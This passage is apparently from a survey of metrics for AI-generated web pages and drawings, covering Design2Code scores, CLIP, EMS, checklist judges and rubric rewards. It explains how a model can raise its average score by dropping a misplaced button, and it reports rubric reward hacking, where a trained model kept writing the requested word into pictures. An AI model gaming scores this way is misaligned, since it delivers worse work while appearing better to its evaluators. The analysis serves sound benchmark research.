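The sums run over matched pairs. Both missing and invented blocks lower the score, because both count as unmatched. The next three scores are averages over the matched pairs alone:

- Text similarity is twice the number of shared characters, divided by the total number of characters in both blocks.
- Position similarity is 1 − max(|Δx|, |Δy|), where Δx and Δy are the distances between the blocks' centres as fractions of the page's width and height.
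- Colour similarity compares the colours of the text, using a standard formula for how different two colours look to people.

The fifth score is the CLIP similarity of the two screenshots. The program first squeezes each screenshot into a square and paints over its text, so the score covers the backgrounds, pictures and general arrangement that the text blocks leave out.

### Three matched blocks

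Suppose a model copies the shop page but gets the price wrong, puts the button on the left, changes the colour of its label and leaves out the note about returns. The heading covers 60,000 pixels, the price and the button 10,000 each, and the missing note 40,000. The colour similarity of 0.70 is assumed.

| Matched block | Text | Position | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summer sale", copied exactly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
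| "Price: $49", copied as "Price: $19", 50 pixels too low | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| "Buy now", 600 pixels too far left, wrong colour | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The matched blocks cover 80,000 square pixels in each page, so the block match is 160,000 / (160,000 + 40,000) = 0.80.

The wrong price would matter most to the shop, but it lowers text similarity by only 0.03, because nine of its ten characters are right. On a real page with fifty blocks, the drop would be 0.002.

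A model can also raise its average score by leaving out a badly placed element. If it drops the button, the block match falls to 140,000 / 190,000, or about 0.74. But the position score rises from 0.78 to 0.98 and the colour score from 0.90 to 1.00, because the faulty pair is no longer counted in either score. The average of the four scores rises from 0.86 to 0.92, even though the shop page has lost its button. Si and colleagues report the scores separately, so readers can see the loss in the block match.

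### Which scores predicted people's choices

For 100 of the pages, Si and colleagues showed people the reference screenshot and two copies, and asked which copy was closer. One copy always came from the baseline, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision. Five people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Their instructions were to compare content first, then layout, then style.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression on half of the pages, using the differences between two copies' scores to estimate the probability that people would choose one over the other. On the other half, it correctly predicted 79.9% of the choices. A positive coefficient means that people are more likely to choose a copy with a higher value of that score when the other scores stay the same.

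| Score | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.76 |
| Block match | 0.74 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.49 |
| Colour | 0.35 |
| Text | −0.35 |

So people mostly preferred the copy that had the right blocks in the right places. Si and colleagues suggest that the coefficient for text is negative because people look at layout, colour and the presence of content more than at detailed wording. Another explanation is that the text score covers only blocks that already match fairly well, and for all but one of the methods in the human study its average was between 94.6 and 98.6 out of 100. Because these averages vary so little, and block match already accounts for missing text, the coefficient is poor evidence that people ignore wrong words.

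One comparison does support the researchers' reading. WebSight VLM-8B, a model that tends to invent text, scored 55.9 on block match, while the researchers' own Design2Code-18B scored 78.5. People rated the two about equally, with 65% and 63% wins or ties against the baseline. WebSight's pages had better colours and slightly better positions, which seems to have made up for the wrong words, since people comparing screenshots also judge appearance. Si and colleagues therefore argue against treating human preference as the final standard.

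The same caution applies to the most quoted result from Design2Code. People judged 49% of GPT-4V's pages interchangeable with the originals, and preferred the design of GPT-4V's page in 64% of cases. To count as interchangeable, two pages had to be able to serve the same functions, which judges can't tell from a pair of screenshots. The five judges also agreed only weakly on both questions.

### A good CLIP score and 2.6% of the votes

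In the Design2Code results, CLIP similarity can fail to reflect large differences in content. With a plain prompt, the small model DeepSeek-VL-7B scored 39.7 on block match and Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision scored 80.2, yet their CLIP scores were 84.5 and 84.4.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DOne*, found a sharper conflict with human judgment. They compared four ways to copy a page with a general model. S2C asks for the code directly, and CoT2C asks the model to reason first. DCGen cuts the screenshot into pieces, writes code for each and joins the results. The researchers' own system, DOne, uses trained detectors to divide the page and find its elements, then has the model write an outline before the code.

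Twenty developers and designers looked at copies of 50 real pages, in random order and without the methods' names, and picked the copy closest to each original. The table shows their votes beside the automatic scores. The CLIP scores come from 200 pages with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the underlying model, and the other scores from 50 pages with Qwen-VL-Max.

| Method | CLIP | Block match | Text | Position | Colour | Share of votes |
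|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 0.648 | 0.294 | 0.623 | 0.561 | 0.051 | 15.5% |
| CoT2C | 0.650 | 0.299 | 0.616 | 0.545 | 0.031 | 23.3% |
| DCGen | 0.673 | 0.323 | 0.645 | 0.557 | 0.061 | 2.6% |
| DOne | 0.744 | 0.309 | 0.669 | 0.572 | 0.461 | 58.6% |

DCGen has the second-best CLIP score but received almost no votes. The researchers attribute this to local defects, since participants' comments suggested that DCGen captured the content but distorted icons and misaligned elements. People penalise such defects heavily, even though the defects barely change the single vector CLIP uses to represent the whole page.

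The scores for individual elements also don't reflect the problem, because they compare blocks of text and a mangled icon doesn't affect them. DCGen ranks first on block match, second on text and colour, and only slightly behind S2C on position. Testing on Design2Code could not have exposed the defect either, because its reference pages contain no vector icons and only placeholder pictures.

The vote exaggerates how bad DCGen was, because participants named only the best of four copies. A method that came second on every page would have received no votes. DOne may also have had an advantage that participants couldn't see. It crops the elements it detects out of the screenshot and lets the model insert them into the page. This is the right approach for a logo, but the detector's categories also include buttons and text labels. A cropped button would look perfect even though its label would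 be part of an image instead of text, and the study compared only how the pages looked.

CLIP similarity also worked badly as a training reward. *UI2Code^N* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested different rewards for reinforcement learning on a model that had finished supervised training. With CLIP similarity, the model got worse on Design2Code and on a second benchmark. With grades from a vision-language judge it improved a little, and it improved most when the judge compared the model's attempts with one another. The benchmark scores apparently came from a vision-language judge too, which favours judge-based rewards but doesn't explain why the CLIP reward left the model worse than before.

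Yang and colleagues also write that models with very different block and position scores often get similar CLIP scores. Their own table is weaker evidence for this than the original Design2Code results. CLIP similarity ranks the table's six models in the same order as the position score, with one tie, but covers a narrower range, 3.8 points compared with 9.6.

### What other benchmarks weight

Several later benchmarks combine image measures with measures of text or layout. *Image2Struct* covers web pages, LaTeX documents and sheet music. It computes five image measures: pixel similarity, SSIM, LPIPS, embedding similarity from the Inception network, and a new measure called earth mover similarity (EMS). But it ranks models by EMS and the share of outputs that render, not by a sum of all five.

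EMS is based on the cost of turning one image into the other by moving its contents around. The program divides each image into 8 by 8 patches and finds the cheapest way to match them, where the cost depends on how different two patches are and how far apart they lie. It then compares this cost D with that of a blank image:

EMS = 1 − D(reference, copy) / max[D(reference, black), D(reference, white)]

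EMS lowers the score only slightly when an element has moved a little, whereas MSE harshly penalizes a displaced line. EMS divides the output's distance from the reference by a blank image's distance from the reference. This doesn't correct for the floor score, because the formula uses whichever blank image, black or white, is less like the reference. For a white page with 10% black pixels, that is the black image, which differs from the reference in 90% of its pixels. A blank white page differs in only 10%, so it scores 1 − 0.1/0.9, or about 0.89.

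Roberts and colleagues found that none of their 14 models could read sheet music, yet Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision's rendered music seems to score higher than its rendered web pages. Its average EMS is 0.402 on music, where 58.3% of its outputs rendered, and 0.499 on web pages, where 78.9% did. A caption describes these averages as covering successful renders only, but models that almost never produced a working page have averages near zero, which makes sense only if failures count as zero. If so, Gemini's rendered outputs average about 0.69 on music and 0.63 on web pages. The music score is probably higher because any staff with notes on it resembles any other.

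The web page test also takes one screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels without scrolling. Everything below the first screen could be missing without affecting the score.

*1D-Bench*, whose reference images come from designs for online shops, uses a weighted sum. Its weights are nested, so they must be multiplied together to find how much each part contributes.

| Part of the 1D-Bench score | Weight |
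|---|---|
| LPIPS, converted to a similarity | 0.40 |
| Text blocks found in the copy | 0.15 |
| Other elements found in the copy | 0.15 |
| Positions of text blocks | 0.12 |
| Positions of other elements | 0.08 |
| SSIM | 0.05 |
| Pixel difference | 0.05 |

Half of the score depends on overall appearance and half on the presence and placement of elements. The element terms keep a blank page's score low, since it contains no text or other elements. Unlike Design2Code's element scores, these terms also count icons and pictures, because the program finds them by their edges and searches for each one in the copy.

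The position term is also stricter about small elements. It divides the distance between the two boxes' centres by their average diagonal, and gives zero once the distance exceeds that diagonal. The misplaced 200-by-50-pixel "Buy now" button scores 0 instead of Design2Code's 0.40, and the price that slipped by 50 pixels scores 0.76 instead of 0.95.

Wrong text still lowers the score very little. The match between two text blocks depends 60% on wording, 30% on position and 10% on size, so "Price: $19" in the right place scores 0.94 as a match for "Price: $49". If the page has 20 text blocks, the mistake lowers the total by less than 0.0005 through this term. Invented elements don't lower the terms for found blocks, because those terms average only over the reference page's blocks. The program reads text from the rendered picture, so it can't distinguish real text from words inside an image.

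To validate the score, the researchers made pairs of damaged pages by swapping elements, moving them and altering numbers in the CSS. They then asked 20 people which page in each pair was closer to the original. People's choices correlated with the difference in scores. The damage was mostly to layout, so the check doesn't cover wrong words.

*CANVAS*, by Jeong, Byun and colleagues, tests models on rebuilding mobile app screens in the design program Figma by calling its tools. It measures similarity at three levels, meant to follow the stages of human vision. For low-level features, it uses SSIM. For patterns, a network trained on eye-tracking data predicts where people would look on the original and rebuilt screens, and the score is the overlap between the two attention maps. For objects, another network captions each screen, and the score is how close the captions are in meaning. A fourth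 measure compares the position, text and colour of individual components, much as Design2Code does.

CANVAS reports the four scores separately, but Jeong and colleagues repeated Design2Code's regression with design experts to estimate the weights that would match human choices. The coefficients were 0.98 for attention, 0.73 for captions, 0.58 for components and −0.05 for SSIM, the last indistinguishable from zero. The formula predicted 75% of the experts' choices in the half of the 363 comparisons not used to fit it.

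Once the other measures were known, SSIM added almost no information about designers' preferences between screens. The attention and caption measures would probably miss a wrong price, because changing a price is unlikely to alter a map of where people look or a one-line caption.

### Comparing the code

A program can also compare the two pages' code. A browser reads HTML as a tree, in which each element branches from the element that contains it. In the shop page, `body` contains `header`, `main` and `footer`, and `main` contains a paragraph and a button.

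TreeBLEU is the share of the reference tree's parent-and-children groups that also occur in the copy. Tree edit distance, on which the TEDS score for tables is based, is the smallest number of elements one must insert, delete or rename to turn one tree into the other. Suppose a model's copy of the shop page looks identical to the original and differs only in using the general-purpose element `div` in place of `header`, `main` and `footer`. The reference has four groups: `body` with its three parts, `header` with its heading, `main` with the price and button, and `footer` with its note. Each group contains at least one renamed element, so TreeBLEU is 0. The edit distance is 3 out of 8 elements, which gives a similarity of about 0.63.

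The difference matters slightly, since `main` helps a screen reader find the content, but a score of 0 greatly overstates it. Different pages can also have the same tree, because the tree contains neither the CSS nor the scripts. For example, a page with a red button can have the same tree as one whose button is white or doesn't work.

The original code of a real web page is hard to use as a reference. The average Design2Code page contains 31,216 tokens of code, but Si and colleagues let the commercial models write at most 4,096, so any copy would differ drastically from the original file. Huang and colleagues decided that production code was too cluttered to compare with, so for their element scores they had two models rebuild each reference page in clean HTML, then checked the rebuilt pages by eye.

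The survey sorts the field's measures into five families.

| Family | What it compares | Examples | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual fidelity | The rendering and the reference image | CLIP similarity, SSIM, block match | Structure, and how easy the code is to maintain |
| Structural similarity | The structure of the two programs | TreeBLEU, tree edit distance | Correct code written in a different way |
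| Code correctness | The results of running the code | Share of programs that compile or pass tests | Appearance |
| Behaviour | The running page | Share of tasks a user can complete | Needs software that can operate the page |
| Judges | Either the picture or the code, against a list of criteria | Grades from a model | Results are hard to reproduce |

Some checks use only the code, without a reference. Yang and colleagues worried that training on rendered pictures would teach their model to pin elements to fixed coordinates. On Design2Code, 0.7% of elements had absolute positions before reinforcement learning and 0.5% after. This rules out an increase in absolute positioning on that benchmark, but not fixed pixel widths, which can also break a page on a phone. Rendering each page at a second width would have tested for this problem directly.

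The survey describes a comparison in which the model with the highest visual fidelity wrote the least maintainable code. It recommends never optimising for pixel match alone.

### Testing what the page does

A behavioural test operates the page. For the shop, a program could open the copy in a window 390 pixels wide, look for the button, click it and check that the basket now contains one item. All three faulty copies would fail, even though their screenshots match the original's exactly.

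The survey cites individual studies in which only 20% to 52% of interactions worked on pages with CLIP similarities of 0.71 to 0.79. It doesn't present these figures as an estimate for the whole field, but they show that a page can be a fair visual copy while about half or more of its interactions fail.

Part of that gap may come from the task. A picture of a "Buy now" button doesn't show whether a click should open a basket or a payment form, so a model that sees only the picture has to guess. Benchmarks for interactive pages therefore provide more, such as a video of someone using the page or a series of screenshots. A low score for behaviour is evidence of a weakness in the model only if the model received that information.

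The tests also have to be repeatable. According to the survey, an AI agent given a loose instruction such as "test the login function" behaves differently each time, so the scores vary. The benchmark Vision2Web instead gives the agent a fixed sequence of steps and lists what to verify at each one. It puts unrelated functions into separate sequences so that a failed login at the start doesn't also count against the search box, the basket and other features the agent never reached.

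### Where recent models stand

*1D-Bench* tested five models released in late 2025, all of which have since had successors. Each model received the reference image and a sometimes faulty file exported from the design program, and wrote a project in React, a framework for web interfaces. In the multi-round test, the model then received its rendering, its score and a heat map of the differences, and could revise its files. The final score is the average similarity of the pages that rendered, multiplied by the share of pages that rendered.

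| Model | Final score (one round → several) | Pages that render (one round → several) | Similarity (one round → several) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0 → 80.4 | 90.9% → 97.7% | 81.4 → 82.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.6 → 79.5 | 100.0% → 97.7% | 79.6 → 81.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.8 → 79.1 | 63.6% → 93.2% | 78.3 → 84.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 59.0 → 61.9 | 94.7% → 97.4% | 62.3 → 63.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 3.7 → 5.2 | 6.8% → 6.8% | 54.0 → 77.0 |

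After several rounds, the top three models are within 1.3 points of one another. Most of the improvement comes from fixing projects that didn't build. GPT-5.2 gains the most, and its pages end up closest to the reference images, but it finishes third because a few more of its projects still fail. The score does not depend on whether the buttons on a page work.

Results on Design2Code are harder to compare over time. In the original paper, GPT-4o scored 93.0 on block match and 90.4 on CLIP similarity. In Yang and colleagues' 2026 paper, the much newer GPT-5 scored only 89.1 and 81.6, and its text and colour scores were also below GPT-4o's original ones. But the vision-language judge in the 2026 paper scored GPT-5 at 89.7 and GPT-4o at only 35.3. The two papers probably ran the pages or the scoring program differently, so a score from one can't serve as a baseline for the other.

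## Scoring drawings with questions about their content

A similarity score needs a reference image, and a written request doesn't come with one. Someone who asks for a poster with three numbered steps would accept many different posters, and can check any of them by looking for three steps in the right order. Researchers check pictures made from text prompts in the same way. They break the request into small questions, have a vision-language model answer each one from the picture, and report the share of questions the picture passes.

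### How AgentDrawBench scores a drawing

*How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (Zhou, Ban and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgentDrawBench, a set of 200 text prompts that range from photographic scenes to diagrams. The systems receive only words, so the benchmark doesn't test copying. The paper focuses on GPT-6 Astra, which writes JavaScript to draw on a canvas, receives the rendering after each turn and can revise the picture for up to 12 turns. The researchers compare it with two OpenAI image generators, GPT-image-1 and GPT-image-2.

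More than half of the prompts, with their checklists, come from Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, who collected long requests that people had typed into a public site for comparing image generators. A language model turned each request into about 30 questions. For "a red cat sitting on a blue chair", the questions would be:

- Does the picture contain a cat?
- Is the cat red?
- Does the picture contain a chair?
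- Is the chair blue?
- Does the cat sit on the chair?

The judge answers yes, no or unclear to each question and has to cite what it found in the picture. The score is the share of yes answers, so "unclear" counts as a failure. A blank canvas fails all five questions, whereas it scored 0.446 in EASEL. Drawing a cat 40 pixels further left than another artist would doesn't lower the score.

A drawing of a red dog on a blue chair is harder to score when the prompt asked for a red cat. Ban and colleagues fail any question that depends on a missing object, so the drawing passes only the two questions about the chair alone. Zhou and colleagues score every question independently, so the same drawing would pass four out of five if their judge took the dog for the cat in the later questions.

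AgentDrawBench measures appearance separately. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compares each drawing with GPT-image-1's picture for the same prompt on up to ten aspects, such as anatomy, lighting and lettering. It makes each comparison twice, swapping the order of the pictures, and a picture wins only if the model picks it both times. The model also gives an overall preference, in which a tie counts as half a win.

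### Right content, unconvincing appearance

| Kind of prompt | Checklist, GPT-6 Astra | Checklist, GPT-image-1 | Checklist, GPT-image-2 | Overall preference for GPT-6 Astra over GPT-image-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 76.5% | 76.8% | 85.4% | 13.0% |
| People and organic subjects | 81.1% | 80.1% | 93.6% | 6.0% |
| Objects and 3D | 82.0% | 67.1% | 87.0% | 24.4% |
| Stylized illustration | 88.5% | 74.7% | 92.4% | 35.2% |
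| Designs and symbols | 94.6% | 58.1% | 94.4% | 92.0% |
| All prompts | 85.8% | 68.8% | 90.7% | 47.7% |

GPT-6 Astra's checklist pass rate is 17 points higher than GPT-image-1's, yet it wins only 15.4% of the comparisons on anatomy, 18.0% on lighting and 28.0% on perspective. It wins 77.6% on lettering. A program can produce a headline by specifying the letters and a font, but it has to build a hand or a shadow from curves and gradients.

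The two measures differ most on scenes and people, where both systems pass almost the same share of questions but the judge nearly always prefers the image generator's picture. The overall preference of 47.7% averages very different results across categories, so a benchmark with more portraits and fewer posters would have given a much lower figure. The paired comparisons also use only the weaker of the two image generators.

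Ban and colleagues found a similar split among image generators. Recraft-v4 ranked 29th on the public site, where people vote for the picture they prefer, but fourth of 11 on the checklist. When the researchers trained a small image generator to score well on a model of human preferences, that score rose by 33% while its checklist score fell by about 14%. Training it to score well on the checklist instead raised its checklist score by 8% and didn't raise its preference scores.

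### Asking questions about a copy

Zhou and colleagues also applied the idea to copies. They took 200 images from the benchmark WorldBench, each with a four-option multiple-choice question. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt each image as SVG code before it received the question. In separate sessions, it then answered the question from the original image, from the code alone, and from the rendered code.

| What the model received with the question | Correct answers | Accuracy |
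|---|---|---|
| Original image | 148 | 74.0% |
| SVG code | 138 | 69.0% |
| Rendering of the SVG code | 130 | 65.0% |

The model answered 19 questions correctly from the code but not from the rendering, and 11 from the rendering but not from the code. This gap of eight questions is within sampling error. If each of those 30 questions had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The gap between the original and the code is also within sampling error, with 30 questions answered correctly only from the original and 20 only from the code. The drop from the original to the rendering is clearer, with 32 questions answered correctly only from the original and 14 only from the rendering. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ninety.

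This test comes closer than a pixel distance to measuring preserved content. One question is about the number of buttons on a piece of clothing. Leaving out a button would change the answer but barely raise MSE, like the shortened bar in the chart example. The model's accuracy on the original images provides a baseline. It answered 148 questions correctly from the originals and got 22% of those wrong from the copies, though some of these errors are probably due to random variation in its answers.

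The test asks only one question per image, so it checks only the part of the drawing that the question is about. Random guessing gets a quarter of the answers right, and common sense may add more. The test doesn't show how many more, because none of the three conditions withheld the image altogether. The code may also contain information that the drawing doesn't, because an SVG file can name its parts. If the model labelled a small circle "button" while copying, the label would help it answer questions later even if the circle looked like a stain.

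### How often judges agree with people

Errors by the judge directly affect the score, so several teams have compared judges' answers with people's. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for pictures that depend on factual knowledge, such as how a lens bends light. *AesCode* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did it for infographics that models write as web-page code, and used one set of questions for training and a separate checklist for evaluation.

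| Study | Questions | Judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ban and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 1,810 on pictures from text prompts | 93.0% |
| Ban and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B | the same 1,810 | 91.9% |
| Yu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | questions on 480 pictures | 94.5% |
| Gao and colleagues, evaluation checklist | 150 on infographics | 93.3% |
| Gao and colleagues, training questions | 150 on infographics | 89.3% |

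These percentages make the judges look somewhat better than they are, because the human annotator in Ban and colleagues' data answered yes to 70% of the questions. A judge that always answered yes would therefore agree 70% of the time. The two judges in the table approved 15% to 19% of the items the annotator had failed, and a weaker model, Qwen3-VL-32B, approved about half of them. Yu and colleagues' judge caught 80.2% of the errors that people had marked. When a picture had to pass every question, its verdict matched people's for 88.1% of pictures.

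People also disagree with one another. Yu and colleagues separately found that five annotators gave the same answer to only 82.6% of 288 questions. Gao and colleagues left out questions without a clear yes-or-no majority, which probably raised their agreement figures.

*Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) compares a Gemini 3 Flash judge with people on 500 pictures and reports a rank correlation of 0.87. It finds weaker agreement where the score depends on exact lettering and fine layout, which matter most in charts and web pages.

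Paired comparisons, which AgentDrawBench uses to judge appearance, may deserve less trust than checklists. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and vision-language models compared pairs of images for how strongly they expressed a value. The models agreed with one another 74% of the time and people agreed with one another 54% of the time, but the models agreed poorly with people. A majority of people called 30 of the 60 pairs about equal, while a majority of models did so for only 5. Judging values differs from judging anatomy or light, but the result shows that judges can agree because they share a bias. Swapping the order of the two pictures doesn't remove such a bias. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people checked little of their automated grading.

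Gao and colleagues tested whether a checklist predicts which of two infographics people prefer. People preferred the higher-scoring one in 80.7% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. Agreement was 66.7% when the scores were less than 5 points apart on a 100-point scale, and 93.8% when they were at least 15 points apart. For an average of Design2Code's five scores, on pairs of web pages, the corresponding figures were 44.7% and 82.5%. This comparison is unfair to Design2Code because its scores measure closeness to a reference page, while people rated how polished the pages looked without seeing that reference.

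### Captions in place of questions

Zini, Frigieri and colleagues (2025), in *SVGauge*, tried a cheaper way to include meaning. Their score applies to SVG drawings made from text prompts when a reference drawing also exists:

SVGauge = 0.6 · image similarity + 0.4 · caption similarity

The image part compares embeddings of the two drawings after adjusting them for vector graphics. For the caption part, a model describes the new drawing, and a program compares the description with the original prompt.

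Forty people gave 2,461 ratings of how well drawings by eight language models matched their prompts. SVGauge's average scores ranked the eight models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.91. For individual drawings, its correlation was only 0.48, though this was higher than for CLIP's match between picture and prompt (0.38), DINO similarity (0.35) and LPIPS (0.14 in absolute value). A score can therefore be good enough to rank systems but unreliable for grading a single picture, which a training reward has to do. A free caption may also leave out a detail the request depended on, whereas a checklist directs the judge to each one.

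### The same questions for everything, or new ones for each request

A rubric is a list of grading criteria, and it can be the same for every drawing or specific to one request. Ran and colleagues compared the two kinds in RULER, which trains the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to draw SVG pictures from text. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, scores from the fixed rubric had a rank correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of 900 drawings, compared with 0.61 for an automatic aesthetic score and 0.55 for CLIP.

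For the specific rubrics, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six items for each request. They cover whether the subject and its important parts are recognisable, and the quality of the shapes, composition, finish and style. A judge gives each item a satisfaction sₖ between 0 and 1, and the reward is the weighted average

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where the weight wₖ is 4 for composition and 5 for everything else. The table gives the trained models' scores on the fixed rubric.

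| Training reward | Illustrations | Icons |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.432 | 0.395 |
| CLIP, aesthetic and preference scores | 0.464 | 0.262 |
| Fixed rubric | 0.660 | 0.591 |
| Rubric written for each request | 0.693 | 0.683 |

The model trained on specific rubrics beat the model trained on the fixed rubric, even though the test used the fixed rubric's criteria. This is more convincing than the usual result, in which a method wins on the measure it was trained on. The evidence for the judge is weaker. The correlation of 0.79 applies to the fixed rubric with GPT-5-mini, but the training used Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller relative of the model that approved about half of the failures in Ban and colleagues' test.

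Rubrics are also open to reward hacking. Ran and colleagues tried a stricter rubric that emphasised structure and left out style, with an added penalty for readable text. The model still increasingly wrote the requested word into the picture, and its score on illustrations was only 0.536.

Gao and colleagues found a similar advantage for specific questions when training an 8-billion-parameter model on infographics. Their model receives a request and a picture of a possible design made by an image generator. That picture may contain misspelled words or invented content, so rewarding similarity to it would also reward copying its mistakes. The researchers instead have a model write questions about the design's layout and look, such as whether six cards form a grid three columns wide and two rows high. The judge receives the questions and the new infographic but not the generated picture.

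The model's visual score was 75.8 out of 100 when the reward included these questions, 70.5 when CLIP similarity replaced them, and 68.9 when one overall grade from a judge replaced them. The visual score is itself a checklist, so it may favour rewards of the same kind.

Programs in the AesCode system check text, page boundaries and chart data separately, partly by reading the code. One infographic by GPT-5.5 shows why it is useful to have a checklist as well as these programs. Its chart had the right data and got full marks from the program, but the checklist detected a band of text covering part of the chart.

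### Harder to repeat

Anyone with the same two images and the same program can recompute an MSE years later. A checklist score also depends on the model that wrote the questions and the model that answered them, and companies regularly replace both. Yu and colleagues warn that a judge model's reliability doesn't carry over to another model, even with the same questions and scoring rules.

To measure the effect of the question writer, Ban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite the questions for all 310 of their prompts and kept the judge the same. Every system's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but none of the 11 systems moved by more than one rank. A pass rate such as 85.8% therefore means little without its particular list of questions, though the ranking from one list is fairly stable.

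RULER's own results show a larger discrepancy. In the main comparison, the untrained Qwen3-32B scored 0.681 on icons and the trained model scored 0.683. In a separate evaluation over five runs, Qwen3-32B averaged 0.566 and the trained model 0.662. The standard deviation between Qwen3-32B's runs was 0.026, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain its drop. In a blind test, people preferred the trained model's drawings to Qwen3-32B's in 66.1% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, which supports a real lead.

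Using specific questions also costs money. Ran and colleagues spent $2,013 writing rubrics for about 30,700 training requests, and a judge model then had to grade every attempt during training.

Gao and colleagues reduce some of the variation by fixing all 10,727 questions before they test any model. Their judge must name the region of the picture that supports each answer, and an answer without this evidence counts as a failure.

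### Telling a similarity score what to compare

Checklists work without a reference image. When there is one, a user may care about only some aspects of it, such as a poster's layout but not its colours. SSIM, LPIPS and DreamSim don't let the user choose which aspects to compare. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TPIPS (text-prompted image perceptual similarity), which compares two images on an aspect named in a short phrase.

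They collected about a million human judgments on sets of three generated images. For each set, people chose the image that differed most from the other two in a named respect, such as pose, lighting or background. The researchers then trained a vision-language model to give every pair a similarity s for that aspect. The predicted probability that people will pick image 3 as the odd one out is

P(3) = exp(s₁₂/τ) / [exp(s₁₂/τ) + exp(s₁₃/τ) + exp(s₂₃/τ)]

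The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the prediction. Image 3 is the likely choice when images 1 and 2 are much more alike than the other pairs.

| Measure | Agreement with a randomly chosen person |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| LPIPS | 46.2% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the aspect | 58.4% |
| TPIPS | about 64.7% |
| Another person | 67.5% |

On pictures from 17 image-processing programs not used in training, TPIPS was still 10.0 points below the level of agreement between people, while the best alternative was 15.8 points below it.

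In a video of a camera circling a teacup, similarity to the opening frame hardly changes for the phrase "number of cups", but it drops for "cup handle position" as the handle moves from one side to the other. Someone who wants a faithful layout in new colours could in principle score layout and ignore colour, but they would have to specify this because TPIPS does not determine which aspect matters.

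TPIPS also only partly separates one aspect from another. When the reference is a picture of two ducks and the phrase is "number of objects", it scores other pairs of ducks higher than pairs of other things, though it scores pictures with a different number of ducks much lower. The training pictures came from prompts chosen largely for attractive images, so these results give little reason to trust its scores for a phrase such as "height of the third bar". TPIPS also takes far more computation than LPIPS or DreamSim.
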